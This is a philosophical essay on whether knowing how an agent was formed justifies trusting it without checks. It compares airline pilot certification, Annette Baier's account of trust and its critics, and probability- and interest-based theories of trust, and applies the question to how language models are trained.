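# Whether Trust in an Agent Can Rest on Knowledge of How It Was Formed

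## Trust, dispositions and two kinds of evidence

People often trust others because they know something about their background. Patients let a surgeon they met that morning operate on them, partly because they know that surgeons train for years, and parents give the house keys to a grown child whose upbringing they remember well. Philosophers ask when such trust is reasonable, and the same question now applies to language models, computer programs that write text, answer questions and carry out tasks on request. Does knowing how a company trained a model give someone good reason to accept what it does without checking each result? An airline flight is a useful first case because most people know the situation and the rules for pilots are public.

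An airline passenger has no way of finding out how many hours the captain has flown, or whether he failed a test on the way to his licence. Even an airline that wants to hire him needs his written consent to open his file in the federal pilot records database, according to *Access to and Evaluation of Records* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The passenger can't watch him work either, because the eCFR rules for airline operations require him to keep the flight deck door closed and locked while the aircraft is operating with passengers aboard, except when authorized people go in or out. But she knows roughly that airline pilots train for a long time, sit exams and go back for more training every year, and on that basis she trusts the captain enough to sleep during the flight.

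### Trust and reliance

The passenger relies on the seat bolts, the wings and the weather forecast as well as the captain. To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way, whatever its motives, if it has any. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what the factor is. In Annette Baier's very influential view, it is goodwill, meaning the trusted party's concern for the truster or for what the truster has entrusted. Hawley thought that a commitment by the trusted party was enough, whatever the motive behind it.

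From here on, "trust" has Baier's sense of leaving something one cares about in another's care, with discretion over how to look after it, and not expecting harm. The captain has wide discretion. He can refuse to leave the gate, fly around a storm, break off a landing and try again, or land in a different city. The passenger agreed to none of these decisions individually, and she probably couldn't judge them if he asked her.

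One way to tell trust from reliance is to ask how it feels when things go wrong. A broken alarm clock is disappointing, but nobody feels betrayed by it. If the flight hits a flock of birds, the passenger is unlucky; if she learns afterwards that the captain had been drinking, she has a grievance against him. But the captain is on the plane too, and she might count only on his wish to get home alive. On Baier's view that would be mere reliance, even if she could predict his flying perfectly well from that wish. Paul Faulkner is more permissive. He draws a distinction, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, between "predictive" and "affective" trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other person will come through. Affective trust includes the thought that the other person ought to come through and will do so for that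 reason, and only this kind of trust can end in betrayal.

This matters for the question of background because training might support one kind of trust and do little for the other. A good flying school makes it likely that its graduates will land safely, but it is much less clear that it makes them care about their passengers.

### A disposition and a single act

The passenger wants one act, a safe landing at one airport on one night. She has grounds for believing in something more general, a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, including ones not yet met. Glass is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf. A captain can be disposed to stay calm in an engine fire even if he retires without ever facing one.

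Single acts are therefore an unreliable guide to dispositions. An excellent pilot would make twenty smooth landings in calm air, but so might a pilot who would freeze in a bad crosswind. Dispositions don't guarantee acts either, since good pilots sometimes fly badly. A tendency may also be narrower than it looks, so someone meticulous in the cockpit may be careless everywhere else. American regulators apparently expect some connection between how people drive and how they fly, because the eCFR rules on pilot records also require an airline to search the National Driver Register and review a new pilot's driving history before he starts work.

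### What a licence certifies

Formation is the process that gave an agent its dispositions. For a person this is upbringing and training, and for a model it is training by its developers. Knowledge of formation is knowledge of that process, used as a reason to expect certain conduct. Evidence of conduct comes from the agent's own acts, such as a track record, test results or monitoring. Reasoning from formation goes from a cause to the dispositions it probably produced, while reasoning from conduct goes from acts back to the dispositions that probably lie behind them.

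Knowledge of how an agent was formed is easy to confuse with evidence of its conduct, because training usually includes tests. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether a fact would still give some reason for trust without knowing how the trainee performed. "She spent ten hours in a simulator" would, so it is knowledge of formation. "She recovered from the stall on her third attempt" is evidence of conduct, even though it happened during the course.

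A pilot's licence combines the two kinds of evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires airline first officers, as well as captains, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. The standard minimum for the certificate is 23 years of age and 1,500 hours of flying, though some pilots can qualify with fewer hours. The eCFR's *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements* adds a training course, a knowledge test and a practical test.

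The course is part of a pilot's formation. The eCFR's *§ 61.156 Training requirements* sets a minimum of 30 classroom hours, with at least 8 on aerodynamics, 2 on meteorology, 14 on airline operations and 6 on leadership, professional development, crew resource management and safety culture. At least 10 hours in simulators follow, including stalls, recovery from upsets, icing and thunderstorms. The practical test is evidence of conduct. The eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* lists normal and abnormal procedures and emergency operations among the areas tested. The 1,500 flight hours are evidence of both formation and conduct, because the practice shapes a pilot and getting through it is also a record of a sort.

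The eligibility section requires an applicant to "be of good moral character", but attaches no hours or examination to this. Of the requirements, it is the closest to what Baier means by goodwill. Airlines also try to shape pilots' attitudes. According to the eCFR, captains must take training in mentoring, with techniques for "instilling and reinforcing the highest standards of technical performance, airmanship, and professionalism" in new pilots. But this is again part of how pilots are formed, and there is no separate measure of whether new pilots adopt those standards.

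A certificate also leaves out information, since it records that the holder passed but not how many attempts it took. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the crash of an Air Sunshine aircraft off the Bahamas, after which the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot "had a history of below-average flight proficiency". The board then recommended that the FAA require airlines to obtain notices of failed flight checks for every pilot who applies to them. Current eCFR rules require an airline to evaluate a pilot's failed practical tests, accidents and enforcement findings before the pilot begins service. Safety officials already had a system that certified training and a pass, and they decided they wanted more evidence of conduct.

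Airline pilots are also checked throughout their careers. A new airline pilot on a jet flies the first 25 hours under the supervision of a check pilot. After that, pilots have recurrent training and a flight check every 12 months, and captains have extra flight training every 6 months. A captain must also pass a yearly line check, which under the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 121.440*) means at least one flight over a typical route with a check pilot who knows both the route and the aircraft.

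### Doing without case-by-case checks

A case-by-case check means inspecting a particular act or output before accepting it, as an editor does when she compares a translation with the original before printing it. The sleeping passenger can't check the landing this way, because she could judge it only after it happened. The yearly line check isn't a case-by-case check either, because it only samples the captain's flying, and no check pilot comes along on most of his other flights that year. The closest thing to a check on each act is the other pilot, who can speak up or take over.

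Most trust does without such checks, partly because people trust others in too many small ways each day to reflect on every instance, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out. Much of what anyone knows, even their own date of birth, they accept on somebody else's word. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that trust makes cooperation simpler because it removes the incentive to check up on people. The encyclopedia entry adds that this benefit mostly disappears if the truster can only have proper reasons by frequently checking up. A kind of reason that one acquires once, and that then covers thousands of later acts, would therefore be valuable, and knowledge of how an agent was formed is an obvious candidate.

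Checking on someone can also damage trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who secretly follows a friend all the way home to make sure he drives straight there no longer seems to trust him, though it is hard to define how much monitoring is too much. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without undermining trust, because the insurance limits the damage if things go wrong and leaves the driving to the teenager. The life jacket under the passenger's seat is the same kind of precaution.

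Some trust does not rest on evidence at all. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they suspect will misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is an unusual case here because the parents' trust helps to form the teenager, rather than being a conclusion drawn from how he was formed.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

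A language model has a formation too. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To generate text, a computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, a program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually follows. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. No one writes in a rule about honesty or care, and a model fresh from pretraining will continue a medical textbook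 or a swindler's letter, depending on the opening lines.

Post-training, the later stage, shapes how the model behaves towards the people who use it. Developers typically start with example conversations containing the sort of replies they want, which the model learns to predict much as it learned to predict web pages. Next, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Where a computer can verify the result, for instance by running a program's tests, the score can come directly from that check. Some developers also write down the character they are aiming for. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Such a text can guide the people who write examples and compare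 answers, or a model that grades answers against it. It describes what the developer intends, but the dispositions the model ends up with depend on generalization, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain.

### A weak question and a strong one

For a model, knowledge of formation would mean knowing what text it learned from, which answers the raters preferred and what written statement guided them. Evidence of conduct would mean its test results and the record of its use. Whether knowledge of formation justifies trust is a question about both models and pilots, and it has two versions that people tend to switch between without noticing.

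The weak version of the question is whether knowing how an agent was formed gives some reason to trust it. For pilots the answer is surely yes. If the passenger learned that the captain had never taken a flying course, she would want to get off, and her alarm would make no sense if training had no bearing on how he flies. The answer is at least plausibly yes for models too. A customer who heard that a developer had rewarded its model for misleading customers would have reason to be suspicious before seeing any of its answers. These examples don't show how strong such reasons are.

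On the strong version, knowing how an agent was formed is enough to stop checking it. The sleeping passenger checks nothing herself, but she relies on other people's checks, so she is not an example of this. The regulator and the airline know far more than she does about the captain's training, and they still test him every year. A defender of the strong version could reply that the yearly tests mostly guard against fading skills, whereas a model's parameters stay the same until a developer changes them. This reply has some force, but the records that airlines must read include drug test results, alcohol violations and enforcement findings, which have little to do with fading skills. Philosophers who think that rational trust needs evidence of reliability, such as Russell Hardin, would presumably base an initial estimate on formation and keep correcting it in light of conduct.

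Trust based only on how someone was formed is hard to find among people. A father who never checks up on his grown daughter also watched how she behaved during the eighteen years he raised her, so his knowledge of her upbringing is hard to separate from his knowledge of what she did. Trust in a newly trained model can come closer, because when training ends its developer may know every step of the process and have no record of the model's conduct beyond the developer's own tests.

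## Baier on trust, upbringing and training

A father asked why he trusts his grown daughter would probably mention her childhood. Annette Baier, a New Zealand philosopher who taught at the University of Pittsburgh, does not claim that knowing how someone grew up can be reason enough to trust them in *What Do Women Want in a Moral Theory?* (1985), in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), her best-known paper on trust, or in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991). Readers might expect the claim from her because she complained that moral philosophers had concentrated on contracts between equal adults and neglected the trust between parents and children. She also held that morality depends mainly on the people who bring up the next generation. But several things she says count against the claim.

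### Trusting someone with something

Baier gives an example of reliance without trust, in which customers learn that someone deliberately poisoned food sold at their shop. If they have no other shop, they will go on buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. But they no longer trust the people around them, because they now depend on other people's fear rather than their goodwill. Relying on someone's habits isn't trust either. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock, but he would not have let them down by sleeping in.

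Anyone who depends on another person's goodwill can be harmed if that goodwill ends. Baier therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The truster gives someone an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they won't take it.

Following John Locke, Baier modelled trust on entrusting, a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C. C is something A cares about and puts at risk, such as a child, a secret or her own safety. C also limits what B is trusted to do. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has behaved in an untrustworthy way even if he meant well, because the parents entrusted him only with their child.

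Within those limits B has discretion. A reader for the journal objected that a child whose parent sends him to post a letter has none, since he only has to put it in the box. Baier replied that the authorities seal mailboxes in Washington on Inauguration Day as a security precaution. If the box is sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge or wander across the city looking for another box, though neither of them thought of this beforehand. Adults have discretion too, since a householder could not list every acceptable way of clearing her drains unless she were a competent plumber.

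Knowledge of someone's background could be most useful when that person has discretion. A truster who can't say in advance which acts would be right needs some reason to expect good judgement in unforeseen cases, and a good upbringing or training might provide one. But discretion also makes bad conduct easier to hide. A surgeon who has been careless, or worse, can present the result as an honest decision that turned out badly, keep the patient's trust and do more harm later. Baier regarded this exposure to harm that one hasn't yet noticed as the special risk of trusting. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least when the person had some control over what others saw.

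### Grounds for confidence

Baier's standard for reasonable trust is fairly easy to meet. The truster must have good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

Baier thought the best reason to trust someone with something is that they care about it too. A child can trust her parents with her health because it matters to them, so that in harming it they would harm themselves. The best reason to think that someone else cares about one's own good in this way is being loved by them. Love doesn't ensure agreement about what to do, but it rules out the suspicion of ill will. Less admirable motives can also support trust. A child who feels that her parents prefer her brother may still have plenty of evidence that they want her to be healthy and successful, out of pride or a wish to continue the family name.

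People trust strangers mostly on the basis of roles and customs, and they expect workers to do what their jobs require. Baier observed that the mere existence of a standard occupation creates some trust in whoever holds it. When a plumber from the municipal drainage authority arrives, she assumes that he is skilled and bears her no ill will. He would have to trust her in much the same way, she says, if he sent his son to her course in the history of ethics. Training is presumably part of the reason plumbers as a group deserve this trust, but she mentions only the job.

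The third consideration is whether the truster has reason to suspect contrary motives. Baier's example is an old-fashioned household in which the father leaves raising the children to their mother. He can sensibly trust her even if he disagrees with some of her methods, as long as he thinks she knows better or wants the same things for the children. He would be foolish to trust her if he had evidence that she was raising the daughters to overthrow men like him. Even then, he might go on trusting her for a while if he were confident that her loyalty would win out over her rebellious wishes. But if only fear of punishment kept her dutiful, he would be relying on her rather than trusting her, and a sensible man would leave her almost no discretion.

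Upbringing is not on this list. It might explain why someone loves other people or takes a job seriously, and so could underlie all of these grounds, but Baier's truster considers the person's present concerns and position, not how those arose.

### The truster's upbringing and the trusted person's

When Baier does write about upbringing, she often means the truster's own. On her account, trust begins in infancy and without reasons. A newborn has to accept milk from somebody, and a species whose infants suspected poison would not survive long. At first she took this readiness to be held and fed as the mark of infant trust. In a note to the lectures, she preferred the psychologists' view that infants show trust by letting a parent out of their sight, confident that the parent will come back. Either way, nobody has to earn an infant's trust, and it lasts until something destroys it. If no trust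 were innate, Baier thought, it would seem "a miracle that trust ever occurs".

Infant trust can't be a case of trusting someone because of how they were formed, since a baby knows nothing about her mother's childhood. Infant trust explains how people become capable of trust, but not whom they should trust later. A person's upbringing can even make her a worse judge of whom to trust. In the lectures, Baier imagines that she has grown up expecting men to defend her. When angry Australian magpies attack, her male escort uses her as a shield. She says she would blame him, but would blame herself more for having believed in male protectiveness.

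The trusted person's upbringing matters for a different reason, which is clearest in the 1985 essay. Baier argued there that modern moral theories depend on the work of raising children but don't account for it. An obligation to keep promises has no effective hold on someone who never learned to take promises seriously, and a child learns to take them seriously only if somebody brings her up to do so. Baier mentions war orphans who grew up without love from anyone and became adults quite willing to break their word. The theories mostly don't explain who failed in which duty to these children. Adding a duty to raise children lovingly wouldn't solve the problem, because children seem to need love, not merely conscientious care, and it is doubtful that anyone can love out of duty.

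She went on to compare threats and punishments to a crutch. Morality's main support, she wrote, has to come from those who do the work of "rearing and training persons" whom others can then trust. Some of these persons will hold power over others, and most will make promises and look after somebody who depends on them. The alternative is David Hume's sensible knave, who exploits other people whenever it pays while staying within the law. Baier thought it useless to argue with him or condemn him. Only pressure in what she calls "the morally formative stage" could have given him a heart that rebels against living that way.

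This is the closest any of these texts comes to the claim people attribute to Baier, and it is a claim about causes. She says that good rearing makes people trustworthy, but it doesn't follow that knowing how someone was reared gives us enough reason to trust them. Similarly, good food in childhood helps people grow tall, but looking at a man is a better way to judge his height than asking what he ate as a child.

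Baier also observed that men have long counted on women to raise sons fit for "traditional men's roles" and daughters who would repeat their mothers' trustworthiness. This kind of upbringing often worked. A husband could have truthfully said that he knew how his wife's parents had raised her and could therefore trust her with the house. But they had raised her to serve an arrangement that Baier considered exploitation, and in the 1985 essay she praised the "principled betrayal of the exploiters' trust" as a virtue, though a tough one.

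Baier discussed earlier philosophers mainly to show what they had left out. Aristotle's virtuous person needs a wise teacher to show him how much anger, pride and fear to feel, so he must trust that teacher, and Baier complained that Aristotle never discusses this trust. She thought John Rawls, known for his theory of just institutions, did better because he tried to explain how children develop a sense of justice. But she pointed out that his explanation assumes the parents love the child, and nothing in his list of duties ensures that they do. From Hume she took the idea that institutions go on shaping people's motives after childhood. Property and contract, for instance, turn self-interest in directions that are less harmful to others.

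### An argument Baier did not make

Baier did not write a defence of the father, but one can be reconstructed from her remarks, roughly as follows. People's concerns come in large part from how others brought them up, because moral pressure has most of its effect in childhood and early youth. So the father, who knows that his daughter had a loving and decent upbringing, has some reason to believe she cares about other people. He also has no reason to suspect her of contrary motives. That is enough for reasonable trust by Baier's 1986 standard. A concern also guides people in situations nobody foresaw, which a mere habit may not, so he can leave her a good deal of discretion without keeping watch.

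This argument would fit near the end of Baier's lectures, where she asks what useful things one could find out about another person "without unreasonable effort", given that one often can't discover their motives in detail. How they grew up or trained is a natural answer. A passenger can look up what airline pilots have to study far more easily than she can find out what a particular captain cares about. Baier also asks what credentials should count in choosing whom to trust. She leaves the question open, but tentatively suggests trusting people who welcome a more equal division of power, help those who have less of it and give up high positions themselves. But one learns this mostly by watching what people do.

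She would have had at least two reasons to resist the reconstruction. She thought that power corrupts people fairly reliably, and that the danger comes from the ruler's position as well as the ruler's character. She wrote that we should not trust even ourselves with too much power. If she was right, voters who know that a politician had excellent parents still know little about what he will be like after twenty years in office. She praised the US Constitution because it limits what people in high office can do, whoever they are and wherever they came from.

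She also thought that complete knowledge would leave no room for trust. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes her article "Trusting People" (1992), which says that only those with "only limited knowledge, and usually even less control" can trust. She adds that an all-knowing and all-powerful God therefore could not trust anybody. Likewise, a father who understood his daughter's formation so well that he could foresee everything she did could not trust her, though a father is unlikely to know this much.

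Not every kind of formation would help, either. In the lectures Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The father pulls him out, and Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. Baier remarks that the mother is entirely dependable, since she will attack anyone who endangers her child, like a mother cat or "a well-programmed robot". But trustworthy people, in Baier's view, use judgement and sometimes surprise those who trust them. Baier says much the same of a relative who sends flowers on every birthday because he has given his bank a standing order. Training that only drilled fixed responses into people would therefore make them reliable without making them trustworthy in her sense. Similarly, a developer who showed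 that training had made a language model predictable would still not have shown that it had goodwill, if a model can have any.

### Watching the builder

Baier's lectures allow for some checking within trust, though a note in her later essay *The Possibility of Sustaining Trust* (1994), taken by itself, could suggest that any check is a failure of trust. The note sums up trusting as "willingness not to control and monitor the trusted". In the lectures, she says that to trust someone is to delay the accounting without cancelling it. University presidents have to answer for their work, but "the accountant's audits, so to speak, will be infrequent", because constant checking is impractical and sometimes undesirable. People normally trust each other on some matters and check on others, and disputes arise when they disagree about which are which.

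Baier describes two ways a client can misjudge how closely to check on a builder. If he stands over her and queries every move she makes, she may refuse to finish the job, and if he knows so much about building, he had little reason to hire her. But he can also be so afraid of insulting her that he won't ask about a simple miscount, which anyone could have made and which he could point out without offence. Babysitters are a middle case. Baier thought a surprise visit would be offensive, but that with an untried sitter it is only sensible to arrange to phone during the evening, and then to stick to the arrangement. Apparently a sitter is checked on less once there is evidence of how she has done the job before. Baier does not say whether a course in child care would have the same effect.

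Baier thinks the hardest questions concern the timing of the audits. She imagines a country that has agreed to let an ally defend it against missiles and not to retaliate itself. The country would want evidence that the ally is defending it successfully now, as well as a good past record. But "now" could mean today or this minute. Knowledge of how the ally's crews had trained would have the same problem, because it too would be about the past.

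A patient usually knows about a surgeon's training only from a certificate, and Baier pointed out that uniforms, badges and the framed certificates on professionals' walls are all "fairly easily faked". Travellers hand their passports to whoever is sitting in the right booth. People would go mad, she thought, if they couldn't take such appearances on trust. Her remedy was for societies to design certification procedures, watch how well they work, and set up further procedures for inspecting and repairing them, rather than for each patient to investigate her own surgeon. The call for fuller pilot records after the Air Sunshine crash was a proposal for this kind of repair.

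Inspection has to stop somewhere, though, because the inspectors would need inspecting too. Baier noted that the United States lets its Supreme Court judges serve for life with almost no checks on their honesty. She suggested that when abuses come to light, changing who trusts whom with what may work better than adding another layer of penalties.

The people who form others need checks too. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper quotes Baier as saying that a good follower of Hume will want to "keep a careful check" on how parents and schoolteachers, as well as judges and the police, use their power. In the lectures, Baier mentions godparents as a way to supervise parents. So if the daughter's trustworthiness rests on her parents' work, Baier would want someone to have supervised them.

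Evidence of past conduct can mislead just as badly. Baier tells of a student who rented a cottage in the west of Ireland through her tutor. For a month the farmer who owned it brought her milk every evening, usually with one or two of his children, and often stayed for a cup of tea. On the last evening he came alone and tried to rape her. The tutor knew the farmer well and the month had passed without trouble, but neither protected her. Baier still did not think the student should have distrusted him from the start, because avoiding such a betrayal was not worth constant suspicion of the people one depends on every day.

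### Knowing what the other person relies on

Baier also proposed a moral test for trust, which is whether it could survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. If a husband relies on his wife's fear of his anger, or on her servile devotion to him, the relationship fails the test. Baier expected that once the wife found out, she would begin to lose the fear or devotion and look for ways to get round him. A patient's reliance on a surgeon's professional pride passes, because a surgeon who learns of it has no reason to take less pride in her work and may well take more. Relying on love or on concern for a shared good also passes. Relying on good nature is less certain, since some people mind much more than others when someone takes advantage of it. Baier allowed exceptions, such as relying on thieves' fear of the police, which is no worse if the thieves know about it.

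When others rely on someone because of her upbringing, the result of Baier's test depends on which disposition they are counting on, since she cannot undo her childhood but can lose a disposition it gave her. Suppose a manager gives two employees keys to the cash box because he knows how their parents raised them. One grew up in a shop, where her parents taught her to count the till twice and to be proud when it balanced. If she learns why she has a key, she will probably be pleased. The other grew up in a house where nobody dared to answer back, and the manager is counting on her to keep quiet about the money he borrows. If she learns why she has a key, she may well start to speak up. The manager knows equally well how both were raised, but only his trust in the shopkeepers' daughter passes Baier's test.

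The test depends on Baier's assumption that normal people have enough pride to resent it when others exploit their weaknesses. She admitted that if this were false, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass". An upbringing can crush that pride. If parents have taught a girl so thoroughly to serve that she is glad to hear that people count on her servility, trust in her will pass the test. Baier doesn't draw this consequence, but it seems to follow from her assumption, and it makes the test weakest where an upbringing has been most thorough. Passing the test also shows only that a relationship is morally decent, so the manager could still be mistaken about the shopkeepers' daughter, who may have been stealing for years.

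Baier herself noted that the test covers only two people at a time and is little help with brief encounters or trust between generations. She also thought that applying it could do damage, because trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", so she advised people to use it only where some distrust already existed. By 1991, in a note to the lectures, she called the test unusable and said it assumed that people understand human motives better than they do. If that is right, the daughter herself may be wrong about which part of her upbringing keeps her honest.

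### Hertzberg and the fifty pesos

In Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950), a boy called Pedro, who has spent most of his life in a brutal street gang in Mexico City, enters a programme for young offenders. The principal hands him a 50-peso note and sends him out on an errand. Pedro could keep the money, but he takes the task seriously. A member of his old gang robs him as soon as he is through the gates, and he is too ashamed to go back. Lars Hertzberg retells the scene in *On Being Trusted*, where he argues that philosophers ask when it is wise to trust someone and so overlook what it is like to be trusted. He names Baier's account as a prominent example. If the principal had left the money on his desk, Hertzberg says, Pedro might have pocketed it and thought it silly not to.

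Nothing in Pedro's past recommended him, and Hertzberg thinks this is why the principal's gesture meant so much. He argues that the weaker the outside reasons for trusting someone, the more strongly the trust binds them. He uses "reliance" for judging a person from past experience. Pedro discovered that he was more to the principal than "a point at which certain predictive lines accidentally meet". If this is right, knowledge of how someone grew up is a ground for reliance, and the more openly trust rests on it, the less it is trust. The point has some force, since a son who hears his father say "I knew you'd give the money back, because that's how I raised you" may well feel that his father has taken the credit.

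Baier is less one-sided than this criticism suggests. She says that proper trust should give the trusted person some opportunity to accept or refuse it. Her moral test depends on how people would react to learning why others rely on them, and much of her paper concerns women burdened by men's trust. Hertzberg's example is also unusual. He concedes that the principal did not truly trust Pedro but was showing him therapeutic trust, hoping to awaken his sense of his own worth. The principal was willing to lose fifty pesos for that. He would have been foolish to send the boy out with the staff's wages for the year, though Pedro might then have felt even more strongly bound.

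It is also doubtful that good reasons always weaken the bond. A mother who has known her daughter for thirty years has better reasons for trusting her than anyone else does, yet the daughter doesn't usually feel less bound by her mother's trust than by a stranger's. Hertzberg counts parents and children among the central cases of trust, and he says that in such cases the two sides know each other more or less intimately. He might reply that this knowledge is part of the relationship and not an outside reason. That seems fair, but then knowing about someone's upbringing can be part of trust when one has lived through it with them. An employer who reads about the same childhood in a file has only an outside reason.

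The two philosophers are close on other points. Hertzberg says that nobody needs a special reason to expect an honest answer when asking a stranger for directions, whereas a lie calls for an explanation. Baier similarly holds that reasonable trust may need no more than the absence of grounds for suspicion. Both also believe that trusting people can change them. According to Baier, good parents use the trust a child already has in them to teach "trusting and trustworthy habits of speech". The father therefore can't treat his daughter's upbringing simply as evidence he gathered and then acted on, because his trust in her was part of how she was raised.

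### Piper on choice

Piper criticizes Baier from nearly the opposite side. Piper says Baier's analysis doesn't address choice and deliberation because it starts from trust that is automatic, unconscious or unchosen. Unlike an infant, a patient choosing between two surgeons or an airline hiring pilots deliberates about whom to trust, and would like to know how much weight to give training.

Baier does give guidance on when to trust. She spells out which beliefs about his wife should lead the old-fashioned father to withdraw his trust, and her lectures are full of advice about telephone calls, contracts and builders. But she deliberately offers no rule. She calls "never trust rashly" a useless maxim, because a person who could tell which trust was rash would not need it. She is also sceptical of the moral principles that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed about the expectations people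 raise in one another. She argues that people can't settle on such principles by discussing them unless they already trust each other to mean what they say. She relies instead on people's judgement, and on institutions that they can redesign when these work badly.

Relying on judgement has a drawback that the replies on Baier's behalf don't remove. If two people know the same facts about a surgeon's training but disagree about how much those facts are worth, she gives them no method for settling the matter. Judgement also comes partly from upbringing, and her own had taught her to expect protection from the magpies. She accepted that people often find out only afterwards whether their trust was appropriate, "when all the accounts, or enough accounts, are in", but the patient has to choose before the operation.

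## Accounts that rest trust on evidence of reliability

Baier leaves the patient to choose a surgeon by her own judgement. Other writers have tried to give firmer guidance by saying what evidence would entitle her to trust. An example makes their proposals easier to compare. A widow is going abroad for a month and needs someone to live in her house and look after her old diabetic dog, which needs injections. A neighbour suggests Owen, who is nineteen. The neighbour knows his parents, who are kind and careful people, and says they brought him up on a farm to look after animals properly. But the widow has never met Owen, he has never had a job, and nobody has left him in sole charge of anything.

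### Trust as a probability

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed that trust is a level of probability. He held that to trust someone is to think it likely enough that they will do a certain thing, when one can't yet monitor them or may never be able to. Contributors to MeatballWiki, a site about online communities, complain that many papers on computer systems quote his definition as if it settled the question.

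Economists have a similar notion, according to Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*. They assume that people try to spend as little as possible on finding things out and can attach a probability to any future event, using every belief relevant to the decision.

On this view, anything that changes the widow's estimate is a ground for trust. The neighbour's report about Owen's parents counts, and she can still trust Owen without a record, although she has less evidence about him. But the probability is subjective, so his star sign would count too if she believed in astrology. Gambetta's definition therefore covers how much she trusts Owen but not whether she is right to.

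The probability she needs depends on what she could lose. Suppose a trip during which the dog stays well is worth 1 to her, and a trip during which it dies is worth −9. If p is the probability that Owen manages, the trip is worth taking when p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 is above zero, so p has to be more than 0.9. If he only has to water the garden, and the worst outcome is −2, p has to be more than two thirds. A widow who puts Owen at 0.8 because of his parents would let him water the garden but find someone else for the dog.

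A single number also leaves out things that she needs to know. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) argues that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that the truster must have a "theory of the mind" of the other person. The widow's 0.8 might mean that Owen certainly cares about animals but may fumble the needle, or that he is good with needles but may go to a party and forget. A vet could correct his needle technique in ten minutes. A farm upbringing is evidence about both his skill and his concern, whereas a course in giving injections would be evidence mostly about his skill.

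The most common complaint against Gambetta is that his account doesn't distinguish trust from reliance. The widow also has an estimate of how likely the boiler is to last the month, but she only relies on the boiler.

### Trust as a judgement about interests

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought trust required more than a good prediction of what someone will do. On his account, the widow trusts Owen if she has reason to expect that he will treat her interests as part of his own because he wants his relationship with her to continue. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". The grounds for trust are facts about what the other person stands to gain by continuing the relationship.

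Hardin's account gives less weight to Owen's upbringing than Gambetta's does. If Owen leaves for university the day after the widow returns and never expects to see her again, his good upbringing gives her little of the evidence Hardin asks for. She might do better with a boy from a rough family who hopes to look after her house every summer. Upbringing can still matter indirectly, since Owen's parents may have raised him to care what the neighbours think, which would give him an interest in her good opinion.

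Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the trust entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that Hardin's account counts some untrustworthy people as trustworthy. She describes an employer who treats his female employees well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He looks after enough of their interests to preserve the relationship, so he seems to qualify. The women would surely disagree if they knew his motive, and Baier's moral test would reject the relationship for the same reason. McLeod allows that the account suits people who know little about each other's motives beyond where their self-interest lies, as is often the case in business.

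### Assessing the speaker, and looking for trustworthiness

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argued that a hearer may not believe a speaker merely because nothing seems wrong. The hearer must assess whether the speaker is sincere and knows about the subject, and stay alert as the conversation goes on. In Fricker's view, people need not reason this out each time. Most adults notice without trying when a stranger giving directions starts to guess.

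Suppose Owen tells the widow that he has injected calves. What she has heard about the farm makes this plausible, and she doesn't need a record of employment to believe him. But Fricker would presumably also want her to listen to how he describes it. If he can't say where the needle goes, his upbringing shouldn't be enough to make her believe him.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else, and she rejected the common complaint that society needs more trust. To place trust this way, people need evidence they can assess, usually of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. She didn't ask for proof, because someone with a guarantee has no need to trust.

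Owen would partly meet this standard. The neighbour's report is some evidence that he is honest and knows animals, but he has not had time to show that he is reliable. A sensible first step would be to leave him with the dog for a weekend. O'Neill largely opposed more inspection, though she is sometimes taken for an advocate of it. Her lectures attack the targets and league tables that British governments had imposed on schools and hospitals, partly because these led professionals to serve the targets instead of the pupils and patients.

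### Trust as more than a forecast

Several philosophers think that no estimate of what someone will do, however good, amounts to trust. Richard Holton gives the example of a drama class exercise in which a student stands inside a circle of people, who spin her round with her eyes shut until she loses her bearings. She then falls backwards for them to catch. Holton says that she can be quite uncertain whether they will catch her and decide to trust them anyway.

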